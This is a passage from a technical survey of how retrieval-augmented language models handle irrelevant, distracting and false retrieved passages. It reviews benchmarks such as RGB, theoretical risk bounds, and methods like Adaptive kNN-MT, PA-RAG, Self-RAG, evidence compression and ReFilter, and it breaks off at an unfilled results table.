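The function h(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far an observed average a lies from a supposed true value b, and h⁻¹(c; a) is the value of b above a at which h(a, b) equals c. B⁻¹ is the true risk at which a binomial distribution would give an average as low as r with probability δ/e. If r is 0.30 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.33 with 1,000 calibration examples and 0.39 with 100. The bound applies to the average over many inputs, so single outputs can be much worse.

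This bound works with or without retrieval. Kang and colleagues then prove that retrieval is likely to lower it, provided that three main assumptions hold:

- The retriever scores matching examples above non-matching ones on average, and the gap between the scores does not vary too much.
- The reader is a transformer with a single layer that treats each example as one token, pays at least some attention to matching examples, and predicts better than chance without retrieval.
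- The datastore is large and contains several examples of every possible answer.

Here the retriever returns solved examples, each an input with its correct output. An example matches if its output is also correct for the new input. With a very large datastore, the probability that retrieval lowers the bound is at least 1 − p − 25/(16N), where N is the number of retrieved examples and p depends on the reader and the calibration set. The last term is 0.10 with 15 examples, but it exceeds 1 with a single example, so the theorem then gives no guarantee.

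Their Proposition 4 concerns distribution shift, which it measures by the Hellinger distance. For two distributions that give outcome i the probabilities p_i and q_i, this is

H = √(1 − sum of √(p_i · q_i))

The Hellinger distance H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If a share s of the test questions comes from an entirely new domain and the rest are distributed as before, H = √(1 − √(1 − s)). A distance of 0.2 then means that only 8% of the questions come from the new domain.

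Let V be the variance of the retriever's score gap divided by the square of its mean, M the size of the datastore, and k the expected number of stored examples of the rarest answer. If the distance is at most ρ, the expected number of matching examples among the N retrieved is at least

0.9 · N · (1 − 1.5 · M · [m(ρ) · V]^(k/4))

The factor m(ρ) is 1 when there is no shift and grows quickly with distance. The table shows how large k must be for this formula to guarantee any matching examples, given a good retriever (V = 0.1) and a datastore of 6 million examples, about the size used in the experiments.

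| Distance ρ | Share of questions from a new domain | m(ρ) | Stored examples needed of the rarest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.8 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 7.4 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 970 | No number is enough |

These requirements exclude the cases where people most want retrieval to help. A rare fact may appear in the datastore once rather than 28 times, and a complete change of domain has a distance of 1. The proof also treats each stored matching example as a separate chance to outscore the wrong ones, which is why the guarantee improves so quickly as k grows, but a misspelled name can distort the comparison with all of those examples at once.

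The proposition seems to need another condition. Suppose a retriever's score gap never varies on the calibration data, so V is 0, but half the test questions come from a new domain where the retriever always ranks wrong examples higher. The formula still guarantees that at least 90% of the retrieved examples match, although the true share cannot exceed half.

In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four text-generation datasets, retrieval lowered the bound with all four retrievers tested. A retriever trained on data from the test domain usually gave the lowest bound. Under shift, the bounds held and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. However, Kang and colleagues created the shift by reweighting existing test examples, so they did not test the retriever on a new domain or on misspelled queries. The theory also assumes that the stored examples are correct, so it does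 not cover false passages or those planted by an attacker.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theory shows that retrieval makes a model better, which is a weaker claim than making it less brittle. Leaving aside sampling error, a shift of ρ raises the risk used in the bound from r to

r + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − r) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the risk across calibration examples. Suppose retrieval lowers r from 0.30 to 0.20 and leaves σ at 0.2. At a distance of 0.2, the figures become 0.46 without retrieval and 0.37 with it. Retrieval still gives the lower risk, but its advantage shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09, because the allowance for shift is slightly larger for the model that started with the lower risk.

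## What do irrelevant or false passages do to a model's answers?

Models from 2024 onwards handle irrelevant passages fairly well as long as the retrieved text also contains the answer. They have more trouble with false passages, and they often answer even when the retrieved text gives them no basis for doing so.

### Random, distracting and false passages

Suppose a user asks who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. A random passage might describe a railway station. A distracting passage might report that Abdulrazak Gurnah won the 2021 prize, which gives the model a plausible wrong answer. A false passage would name the wrong winner for 2022. A careful reader can discard the first two by checking whether they answer the question. The false passage appears to answer it, so the model can detect the error only by using another passage or its parametric knowledge.

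Researchers use the word "noise" for all three, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) builds on earlier work in which distracting passages made answers worse and random ones did not. It also confirms, using its own measures, that irrelevant passages from a strong retriever distract models more than those from a weak one, probably because they more closely resemble the right passage. Each mistake by a better retriever may therefore do more harm, even though it makes fewer of them.

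### The right passage among distracting ones

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a test set called RGB. They had ChatGPT write questions and answers from recent news articles, which the models of the time were unlikely to know about, and checked the results by hand. For each question they searched Google, split the pages into passages of up to 300 tokens and kept the 30 that matched best. They then sorted the passages by whether they contained the answer. They gave each model five passages per question and varied how many of the five lacked the answer. The table shows accuracy on the 300 English questions.

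| Model | None of 5 distracting | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 96.3% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.3% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.7% | 86.0% | 82.3% | 60.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.3% | 83.0% | 77.3% | 57.3% |

For most of the models, accuracy fell slowly until only one passage with the answer was left, and then dropped sharply. The experiment can't show how much of this decline was due to distraction, because each distracting passage replaced one that contained the answer. With four distracting passages, the model saw the answer in one passage instead of five.

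In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 500 questions from Natural Questions, using passages returned by the dense retriever DPR. With a single passage containing the answer, the model answered 43.2% of the questions correctly. When they added nine passages without the answer, accuracy fell to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the position of the good passage. The model scored 23.6% with no passages, so the nine bad passages cancelled nearly all the benefit of the good one.

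Chen and colleagues looked at the wrong answers and found three common causes. The first was that the answer was far from the name of the event in some documents, which may have led the model to rely on another passage. When asked whom Iga Swiatek beat to win the 2022 Qatar Open, one model named Ons Jabeur, her opponent in a passage about the US Open. The second cause was speculation in the passages. Before Apple announced its Vision Pro headset, many articles predicted the name "Reality Pro", and a model repeated the prediction although another passage gave the real name. The third cause was confusion between similar concepts. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, a model gave the company's revenue from cars alone, 16.86 billion dollars, instead of its total revenue, 18.76 billion.

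Distracting passages did more harm when a question had two parts, such as who won the Super Bowl's most valuable player award in 2022 and in 2023. ChatGPT answered 55% of these questions correctly with no distracting passages and 34% when two of the five passages were distracting. On single-fact questions, the same change lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a passage that answers one half of the question distracts from the other half.

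Much of this weakness had disappeared in a later rerun of RGB. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, lost no accuracy on single-fact questions as the share of distracting passages rose to four in five. Its accuracy on two-part questions fell from 82% to 80% when two of the five passages were distracting. The newer model may handle distracting passages better, but some of the answers may also have been in its training text, since many of the questions concern events of 2022 and 2023.

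### When no passage contains the answer

RGB also tests what models do when all five passages are distracting. The prompt includes an instruction to reply with a fixed sentence saying that the documents don't contain enough information. ChatGPT used that sentence for 24.7% of the English questions. When any wording that declined to answer was counted, its rate was 45%, the highest of any model in either language. In one typical error, ChatGLM2-6B answered a question about the 2022 Winter Olympics with the medal table from 2018.

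The ability to decline to answer seems to have improved less than the ability to find an answer among distractions. In the rerun by Amamou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini declined at most 42.7% of the time in any of the five set-ups. The low rate is harder to interpret for this newer model because it may have answered some questions correctly from memory, and those answers count as failures in the rejection rate.

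A passage without the answer can also make a model fail on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 23.6% with no passages to 8.0% when every passage lacked the answer, so it failed on at least 66% of the questions it had answered correctly without passages. In some of these cases, the model may have declined to answer instead of guessing. GPT-3 had a similar loss on PopQA when the retriever failed to find a passage with the answer.

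### Can random passages help?

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding random Wikipedia passages to the retrieved ones until the prompt was full almost always made a model's answers more accurate. With four retrieved passages, accuracy rose by as much as 7 percentage points, a relative improvement of 35%. The gain persisted when the random text came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia. If the effect were general, operators could improve their systems by padding prompts with unrelated text.

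Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the main experiments and then looked for the cause. The questions came from Natural Questions, and in the central test the prompt always included a passage known to contain the answer. The original prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if the documents contained none. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens. These are their results for Llama 2 7B:

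| Added passages | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, good passage next to the question | 56.5% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Random, good passage farthest from it | 56.5% | 46.9% | 30.8% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Distracting, good passage next to the question | 56.5% | 42.8% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Distracting, good passage farthest from it | 56.5% | 45.9% | 27.5% | 25.7% | 25.9% | 23.6% |

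Even in the original set-up, random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy by only about 2 points, and only when there were a dozen or more of them and the good passage was next to the question. A single random passage lowered its accuracy by 8 points. MPT, another model of the same size, gained more, rising from 18.1% to 26.8%. Llama 2 also gained more when retrieved passages replaced the good one. Adding 15 random passages to four from the retriever Contriever raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%.

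The clearest clue to the cause came from Llama 3, which scored 14.6% with the good passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. Nearly three-quarters of its outputs were placeholder text (a blank line followed by a phrase such as "extract max 5 tokens"), and almost all of these counted as wrong. Other outputs hit the 15-token limit before giving the answer. Both faults became less common as the prompt grew longer, so random passages appeared to help.

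Mazuryk and colleagues then put the prompt into the chat format the models were trained on, raised the limit to 100 tokens and removed the instructions about five tokens and "NO-RES". The table compares results for the good passage alone with results for the good passage plus 14 random ones, before and after these changes. All the models ran at full numerical precision, whereas the original experiments used compressed weights.

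| Model | Original prompt, good passage alone | With 14 random | Revised prompt, good passage alone | With 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised prompt, 14 random passages lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The choice of prompt mattered much more than the random passages did. With a second revised prompt, which allowed the model to say it was unsure, random passages raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by about 2 points, but no other model improved between 0 and 14 passages.

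Mazuryk and colleagues left part of the original claim untested. They tried the revised prompts only with the good passage next to the question. The larger gains came from adding random text to ordinary retrieved passages, and they reproduced those gains only with the original prompt. The same faults in the output probably explain both results, but showing this would take another experiment.

Random passages can still do harm by displacing useful ones. Muthyam gave each retrieved chunk a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one from the datastore. The results are averages over four configurations of the same small system, with FLAN-T5 as its reader.

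| Chance of replacement | Right source retrieved | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 0.421 | 0.548 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 0.373 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 0.339 | 0.442 |

F1 fell almost exactly in proportion to the share of questions for which the right source was retrieved, with ratios of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.79. If the random chunks had also distracted the reader model, this ratio should have fallen as their number grew. The loss therefore seems to come almost entirely from missing evidence.

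The experiment doesn't show how much the first 10% of replacements lower the model's scores. F1 at that level is 0.548, higher than the best average at any retrieval depth in Muthyam's noise-free runs (0.540). The gap between F1 and exact match is also about twice as wide in the noisy runs, so their scores may not be comparable with the noise-free ones.

### False passages

A test of false passages needs questions the model can answer without help. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT produce such questions, checked its answers and retrieved documents about each question. They replaced the correct answer in the documents with a wrong one. In the prompt, they warned the model that the documents might contain errors and told it to point out any it found and give the correct answer. The table also includes the GPT-4o-mini result from the rerun by Amamou and colleagues.

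| Model and language | Correct without passages | Correct with false passages | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 7% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 96% | 71% | 77% |

ChatGPT abandoned about nine-tenths of its correct answers in English, despite the warning. Even when it detected an error, it gave the right answer only 57% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did far better on both measures, but its accuracy still fell by 25 points on questions it could nearly always answer without the documents. The test is severe in that it deliberately supplied altered documents; in an ordinary search, correct passages might outnumber false ones.

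It isn't obvious that a model should trust its own knowledge over a passage that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues point out that retrieval exists to supply what the model doesn't know, so correcting the retrieved text goes against its purpose. When Izacard and colleagues gave Atlas a newer copy of Wikipedia, it answered correctly because it followed that copy instead of the older facts in its training data. A passage may contradict what a model learned because the passage is false or because the model's knowledge is outdated. The model needs other evidence to tell which, such as a date, a second source, or the implausibility of the claim.

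Telling a model to rely only on the retrieved passages probably makes it guess less often but repeat more falsehoods. Amamou and colleagues also tested set-ups that turn the passages into a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, and give the model that instead. With false passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 35% when the prompt let it use its own knowledge as well, and 0% when a strict prompt limited it to the supplied material. The strict prompt gave the best results on questions that the passages couldn't answer. The model declined to answer 42.7% of those, compared with 12.7% under the graph software's default prompt. The wording of the prompts varied between tasks, so this is not a clean comparison.

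The graph itself may have hurt performance, since every version of it scored below the 71% that GPT-4o-mini achieved with plain passages. A graph reduces a document to bare claims, so the model may lose the surrounding detail that would make a false claim look suspicious.

### Passages as retrievers return them

Cao and colleagues gave models whatever passages a retriever found, whereas researchers in all of the experiments above chose how many bad passages the model would see. They drew 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining several passages) and ASQA (whose answers draw on several sources). They used both BM25 and a dense retriever to search a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 20 million chunks. Each model answered every question without retrieval and with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 passages. The researchers presented the passages in the retriever's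 order, in reverse order and in random order. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the answers were correct.

The results below are for an earlier set of 11 models than the one that included GPT-5. It ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cao and colleagues define three measures, each averaged over all the questions and settings:

- The no-degradation rate, introduced earlier, is the share of cases in which retrieval leaves the answer no worse.
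- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer with a given number of passages is at least as good as the answers with every smaller number. It leaves out the answer without retrieval.
- Retrieval order robustness is 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that one question receives when the same passages appear in different orders.

The order measure penalizes a single differing result heavily. If a model answers a question correctly in two of the three orders, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, their standard deviation is 0.47, and the robustness for that question is only 0.06. If every answer is scored as either right or wrong, an average robustness of 80% means that changing the order changes whether the answer is correct for about 21% of questions. An average of 90% means this happens for about 11%.

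All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy generally rose with the number of passages and changed little with their order. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the retriever's order, while the others did best with the reverse, which puts the best passage closest to the question.

The averages hide many changes on individual questions. When passages were added or reordered, a model would get some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and get others right that it had previously missed. No single order was much better than another, but choosing the best answer from the three orders for each question would have raised accuracy substantially.

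An example shows how the no-degradation rate relates to accuracy. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval corrects 25 of the wrong answers and spoils 10 of the right ones, so accuracy rises to 50 + 25 − 10 = 65%. The no-degradation rate is 90%, because only 10 of the 100 answers got worse. Always choosing the better of the two answers would score 75%, because it would keep the 25 corrections and avoid the 10 losses.

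In this example, retrieval makes a fifth of the right answers wrong and corrects half of the wrong ones. The next table applies the same two proportions to models that answer fewer or more questions correctly without retrieval.

| Correct without retrieval | Broken | Fixed | Correct with retrieval | No-degradation rate | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 40 | 56 | 96% | 60 |
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 65 | 90% | 75 |
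| 80 | 16 | 10 | 74 | 84% | 90 |

The model that knows most has the lowest no-degradation rate, although it is no more easily misled on any given question. It simply has more right answers to lose. Retrieval even lowers its accuracy, from 80% to 74%. In general, if a is the share of questions the model answers correctly alone, b the share of those that retrieval breaks, and c the share of the rest that it fixes, then retrieval raises accuracy only when

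(1 − a) · c > a · b

With b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, this holds until the model can answer about 71% of the questions by itself.

Cao and colleagues found the same tendency in real models. Larger models were more accurate, but some had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was more robust overall than the 70-billion-parameter version. Without retrieval, Mistral Large answered more questions correctly than o3-mini, but with retrieval it answered fewer than o3-mini and fewer than it had alone. Retrieval made its answers worse on about 14% of the questions. If it had kept every correct answer it could give alone, it would have beaten o3-mini with retrieval too.

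A model that gets every question wrong, with or without passages, scores 100% on all three measures. Readers therefore need to consider these scores together with the model's accuracy, both with and without retrieval.

### Why the experiments disagree

Cao and colleagues call the robustness they found surprisingly good, while Chen and colleagues describe models as easily misled, partly because they use different baselines. RGB compares a model's answers with those it gives when every passage is good, whereas the no-degradation rate compares them with the answers it gives without retrieval. ChatGPT's accuracy on RGB fell from 96% to 76% when four of the five passages were distracting. Its no-degradation rate could still have been close to 100%, because the questions came from news that it had probably never seen, so it would have answered few of them correctly without any passages.

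The passages also differ. Wikipedia contains few false statements about the questions in these benchmarks, and up to 100 retrieved passages will usually include the answer. RGB's hardest tests remove the answer or falsify it. Cao and colleagues deliberately left out that kind of corruption, so their high scores are weak evidence of how well a system would do when it searches unreliable websites.

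Distracting passages from a real retriever may be at least as hard to handle as artificial ones. Asking the model to pick out the relevant passages before answering helped in earlier tests with inserted noise, but did not make models more robust in tests by Cao and colleagues. They suspect that irrelevant passages are harder to recognise when they come from a real retriever. If so, models do well with real retrieval mainly because it also returns good passages.

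The models also differ in age. ChatGPT's 9% with false passages dates from 2023 and may be out of date, given GPT-4o-mini's 71%. The two tests have no model in common, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from better models and how much from easier conditions.

### Models trained to search

In most of these experiments, the model retrieves once and then answers. Dai and colleagues warn that when a model searches repeatedly, a single misleading snippet can spread through the whole chain of reasoning.

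In *TRIO*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three systems. Search-R1 is a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason and search in turn. Their own system, also called TRIO, divides the work between three separately trained models: one writes search queries, another decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the third answers. In DRAG, several copies of an untrained model debate what to retrieve. The researchers replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages that the retriever had ranked between 998th and 1,000th, which are mostly irrelevant. They scored answers by exact match on two sets of multi-step questions.

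| System | MuSiQue, normal | 1 of 5 replaced | 3 of 5 replaced | Bamboogle, normal | 1 of 5 replaced | 3 of 5 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% (doubtful) | 46.4% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| TRIO, 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 17.1% | 13.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| TRIO, 4 billion parameters | 15.5% | 14.1% | 12.8% | 46.4% | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| DRAG | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 28.8% | 27.2% | 26.4% |

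Search-R1's score of 1.4% on MuSiQue may be a misprint. The paper gives it as 0.0144 in both the table and the text, but 0.144 would fit the other results much better. On Bamboogle, going from one replaced passage to three lowered Search-R1's score by only 3 points, so a fall from 15.3% to 1.4% on MuSiQue would be surprising. The matching figure in the text doesn't rule out a misprint, since it could have been copied from the table.

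Without that figure, the evidence against Search-R1 comes mainly from Bamboogle, where replacing one passage in five cut its score by more than half. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the scores correspond to 58, 24 and 20 correct answers. On MuSiQue, the same replacement lowered Search-R1's score by about a sixth and the larger TRIO's by about a twelfth. Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning does not guarantee robustness to irrelevant text. The results are consistent with that, but the replacements may also have removed passages that contained the answer, so missing evidence could explain some of the loss, as in Muthyam's experiment.

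DRAG was much less accurate than TRIO throughout, although it lost the smallest share of its score on both tests and would look like the most robust of the four systems if judged only by that drop. Ren and colleagues also tested the systems on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with its own datastore. Search-R1 scored 56.8% there, compared with 64.4% for DRAG and 71.6% for Iter-RetGen, another method that uses an untrained model. It had beaten both by a wide margin on questions about Wikipedia, so its training in search apparently carried over poorly to a new subject. All of these systems are small compared with the search-using models that companies offer in 2026, so the figures are not estimates of how those models would perform.

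## Can models be trained or built to ignore bad passages?

Models can learn to ignore some bad passages, but no method tested so far removes all the damage. Researchers have changed how much weight retrieved items get, trained readers on flawed evidence, filtered passages beforehand and altered the reader's internal calculations. Part of the gain they report comes from better use of good passages or from shorter answers, rather than from resistance to bad passages.

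### Choosing how many neighbours to use

kNN-MT, the translation version of kNN-LM, uses the same number of neighbours and the same mixing weight λ for every word. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, give an example of how this goes wrong. The nearest neighbours supported the correct word, "spreadsheet", but "table" appeared more often among all 32 neighbours and won the vote. A smaller number would have fixed this word but made others worse.

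Their method, Adaptive kNN-MT, makes separate predictions from the nearest neighbour, the nearest 2, the nearest 4 and so on, up to a maximum K. A small added network gives each prediction a weight, and also weights the translation model's own prediction:

p(y) = w₀ · p_model(y) + w₁ · p_1NN(y) + w₂ · p_2NN(y) + w₄ · p_4NN(y) + …

The weights sum to 1 and change from word to word. The small network calculates them from the neighbours' distances and from how many different words the neighbours support. Close neighbours that agree are probably more reliable than distant ones that all support different words. Training the network uses about 2,000 sentences from the test domain and leaves the translation model unchanged. On IT texts, 100 sentences were enough to beat ordinary kNN-MT.

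When Zheng and colleagues raised the number of neighbours from 8 to 32, kNN-MT lost 1.3 BLEU on average and the adaptive version lost less than 0.1. A network trained only on IT texts did nearly as well in the other domains as networks trained in each domain, averaging 46.7 BLEU compared with 47.0.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust k-Nearest-Neighbor Machine Translation*, pointed out that these weights don't take the translation model's confidence into account. They deleted the 20% of datastore entries that the model could predict most confidently by itself. The model should need those entries least, yet deleting them lowered Adaptive kNN-MT's score by 2.1 BLEU, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 1.3. Presumably the search then returned wrong neighbours for easy words, and these overrode the model's correct predictions.

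Their Robust kNN-MT uses the model's confidence in two places. A neighbour's vote becomes exp(−d/T + c), where the correction c depends on how probable the model finds the neighbour's word, both in the current sentence and in the stored one. An increase of 1 in c multiplies the vote by 2.7. The mixing weight becomes

λ = exp(a) ÷ [exp(a) + exp(b)]

where a is a score calculated from the neighbours and b is a score calculated from the model's probabilities. If a is 1, λ is 0.5 when b is also 1, but only 0.12 when b is 3.

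Jiang and colleagues also disturbed the neighbours during training. They added random noise to the stored vectors. When no neighbour supported the correct word, they replaced the farthest one with an artificial neighbour that did. In most domains, the chance of a disturbance started at 100% and fell below 1% after 5,000 steps. The table gives their BLEU scores for the four methods.

| Method | IT | Medical | Law | Koran | Average |
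|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 38.35 | 40.06 | 45.48 | 16.26 | 35.04 |
| kNN-MT | 45.92 | 54.46 | 61.27 | 20.29 | 45.48 |
| Adaptive kNN-MT | 47.88 | 56.10 | 63.20 | 20.43 | 46.90 |
| Robust kNN-MT | 48.90 | 57.28 | 64.07 | 20.71 | 47.74 |

The disturbances contributed little to these gains. Without them, Robust kNN-MT still scored 48.68 on IT texts, so most of its lead over the adaptive method comes from using the model's confidence. The lead also depends on which entries are missing from the datastore. It was 4.5 BLEU after Jiang and colleagues deleted the 60% of entries that the model predicted most confidently, but less than 0.5 after they deleted a random 60%.

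Zheng and colleagues tested the system more harshly with a datastore from the wrong domain. On medical texts with an IT datastore, the translation model scored 40.0 alone, 25.8 with kNN-MT and 37.8 with the adaptive version. On IT texts with a medical datastore, the scores were 38.4, 15.8 and 30.1. (The paper's text swaps the two domains, but the scores without a datastore fit the order given here.) Adaptive weighting prevented most of the damage, but the system still scored lower than the translation model alone.

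The small network could have avoided the loss by putting all the weight on the translation model's own prediction. But it was trained only on text that matched its datastore, so its training included few cases where every neighbour was useless. A fixed λ also limits the harm that bad neighbours can do, whereas learned weights can reduce the share of the model's own prediction almost to zero.

### Training the reader on mixed evidence

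A reader that receives passages in its prompt has no λ to adjust, but further training can change how it treats them. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions paired with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, with the correct answer as the target in either case. They reported that 1,000 examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages while still doing well with relevant ones.

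A later test by other researchers was less favourable. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model on seven question sets with ordinary retrieved passages. The model averaged 56.1%, while Llama 2 without this training averaged 59.9%. It did better than Llama 2 on two sets and worse on five. One of the five was Natural Questions, where it scored 7.6 points lower despite having trained on that set. A prompt unlike the one used in training might explain part of the loss.

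Lee and colleagues also tested two later methods. InstructRAG trains the reader to explain how the noisy passages lead to the right answer. PA-RAG adds preference training, which teaches the model to favour better responses over worse ones, with separate rounds for completeness, robustness and citations. The table compares both methods with Llama 3 8B without this extra training, and separates the questions by whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. SciQ is a set of science exam questions.

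| Reader | Natural Questions, answer present | HotpotQA, answer present | SciQ, answer present | Natural Questions, answer absent | HotpotQA, answer absent | SciQ, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.2% | 73.2% | 71.1% | 20.4% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| InstructRAG | 76.9% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 19.5% | 12.0% | 16.6% |
| PA-RAG | 86.4% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 20.3% | 12.3% | 12.8% |

PA-RAG raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points when the passages contained the answer. When the answer was missing, it did no better on Natural Questions and worse on the other two datasets. The training seems to have taught the model to find answers among distractions, but not to fall back on its own knowledge when the passages lack the answer.

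### Judging passages before answering

Another approach is to assess the passages before using them. Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to decide when to retrieve, and to judge whether each passage is relevant and supports what the model has written. Corrective RAG (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small model that grades the retrieved passages. If the grades are good, the system keeps the useful parts of the passages. If they are bad, it discards the passages and searches the web. If they are unclear, it combines the useful parts with web results.

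Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, tested Self-RAG with GPT-4.1-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Self-RAG raised the F1 score from 0.43 with ordinary retrieval to 0.48 on Natural Questions, and from 0.41 to 0.50 on HotpotQA. The original Self-RAG needs a specially trained model, and the researchers don't explain how they reproduced that training with GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores may come from an imitation that relies on prompts.

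Dong and colleagues' own system labels every passage as supportive, background or irrelevant and extracts any useful evidence. It then checks what is missing and searches again, for up to five rounds. It also keeps a record of the irrelevant passages so that later searches can avoid similar material. The system scored 0.55 on Natural Questions and 0.61 on HotpotQA. Removing the record of irrelevant passages lowered F1 from 0.64 to 0.61 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

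The scores fell only slightly when random documents made up about 70% of the passages. The experimenters apparently added these documents to the five retrieved ones instead of replacing any, so the useful evidence was still available. The extra rounds take a lot of computation because the language model has to assess every new passage as well as write the answer. Judging relevance also gives little protection against false passages, because they may be entirely relevant to the question.

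### Compressing the evidence

Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, trained a smaller model, T5-large, to condense five passages into a summary about 5–7% as long. Llama 3.1 8B then answered from the summary, so it never received any misleading material the compressor left out.

GPT-3.5 wrote the target summaries for training, using only passages that contained the correct answer. The compressor learned to produce the same summaries from all five passages. When none of the five contained the answer, the reader model received no passages and had to answer from what it had learned in training.

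Kim also created false passages by replacing the correct answer with a wrong name. If N passages contained the answer, each had a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the one changed, with the same chance that none was. The table shows how often the final answer exactly matched the correct one when the compressor was trained with and without these false passages.

| Test set | False passages in training | Good passage alone | With an irrelevant passage | With a false passage |
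|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 51.9% | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Natural Questions | No | 51.7% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 74.7% | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| TriviaQA | No | 74.9% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| PopQA | Yes | 66.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| PopQA | No | 64.4% | 58.6% | 53.8% |

Training with false passages raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA when the input included a false passage, but by almost nothing on PopQA. After this training, adding one false passage to a good one still lowered PopQA accuracy by 12 points. The gains may also be smaller in real use, because Kim made the test passages in the same way as the training passages. The compressor could have learned to notice awkwardly substituted names, which would not help with a well-written false article.

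Compression also loses good evidence. When at least one passage contained the answer, the summary kept it only 64% of the time on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 75% on PopQA. Kim nevertheless reports more exact matches with the summaries than with the five full passages on all three datasets, so the shorter text seems to have made up for the losses for this reader model.

### Filtering individual tokens

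ReFilter, which Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, introduced, keeps the passages out of the prompt altogether. A separate network encodes the retrieved text as one vector per token, and a gate gives each token a value between 0 and 1:

g_j = σ(w · [c_j; h] + b)

Here c_j is the vector for token j, h is the reader's internal vector at the end of the prompt, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the gate by a learned weight μ_j for the token's position, adds up the results and inserts them into the reader:

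new h = h + α · normalise(sum of μ_j · g_j · c_j)

The gates don't have to sum to 1, so several pieces of evidence can count fully at once. But as the formula stands, the filter can't switch retrieval off when all the evidence is irrelevant, because the normalising step rescales the sum to a standard size. Cutting every gate to a tenth of its value therefore leaves the inserted vector almost unchanged. Only α controls the vector's overall strength, and α is the same for every question.

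The table shows average F1 on four question sets. The ReFilter columns give results after training on either each test set's own training questions or general data.

| Reader | No passages | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, same questions | ReFilter, general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
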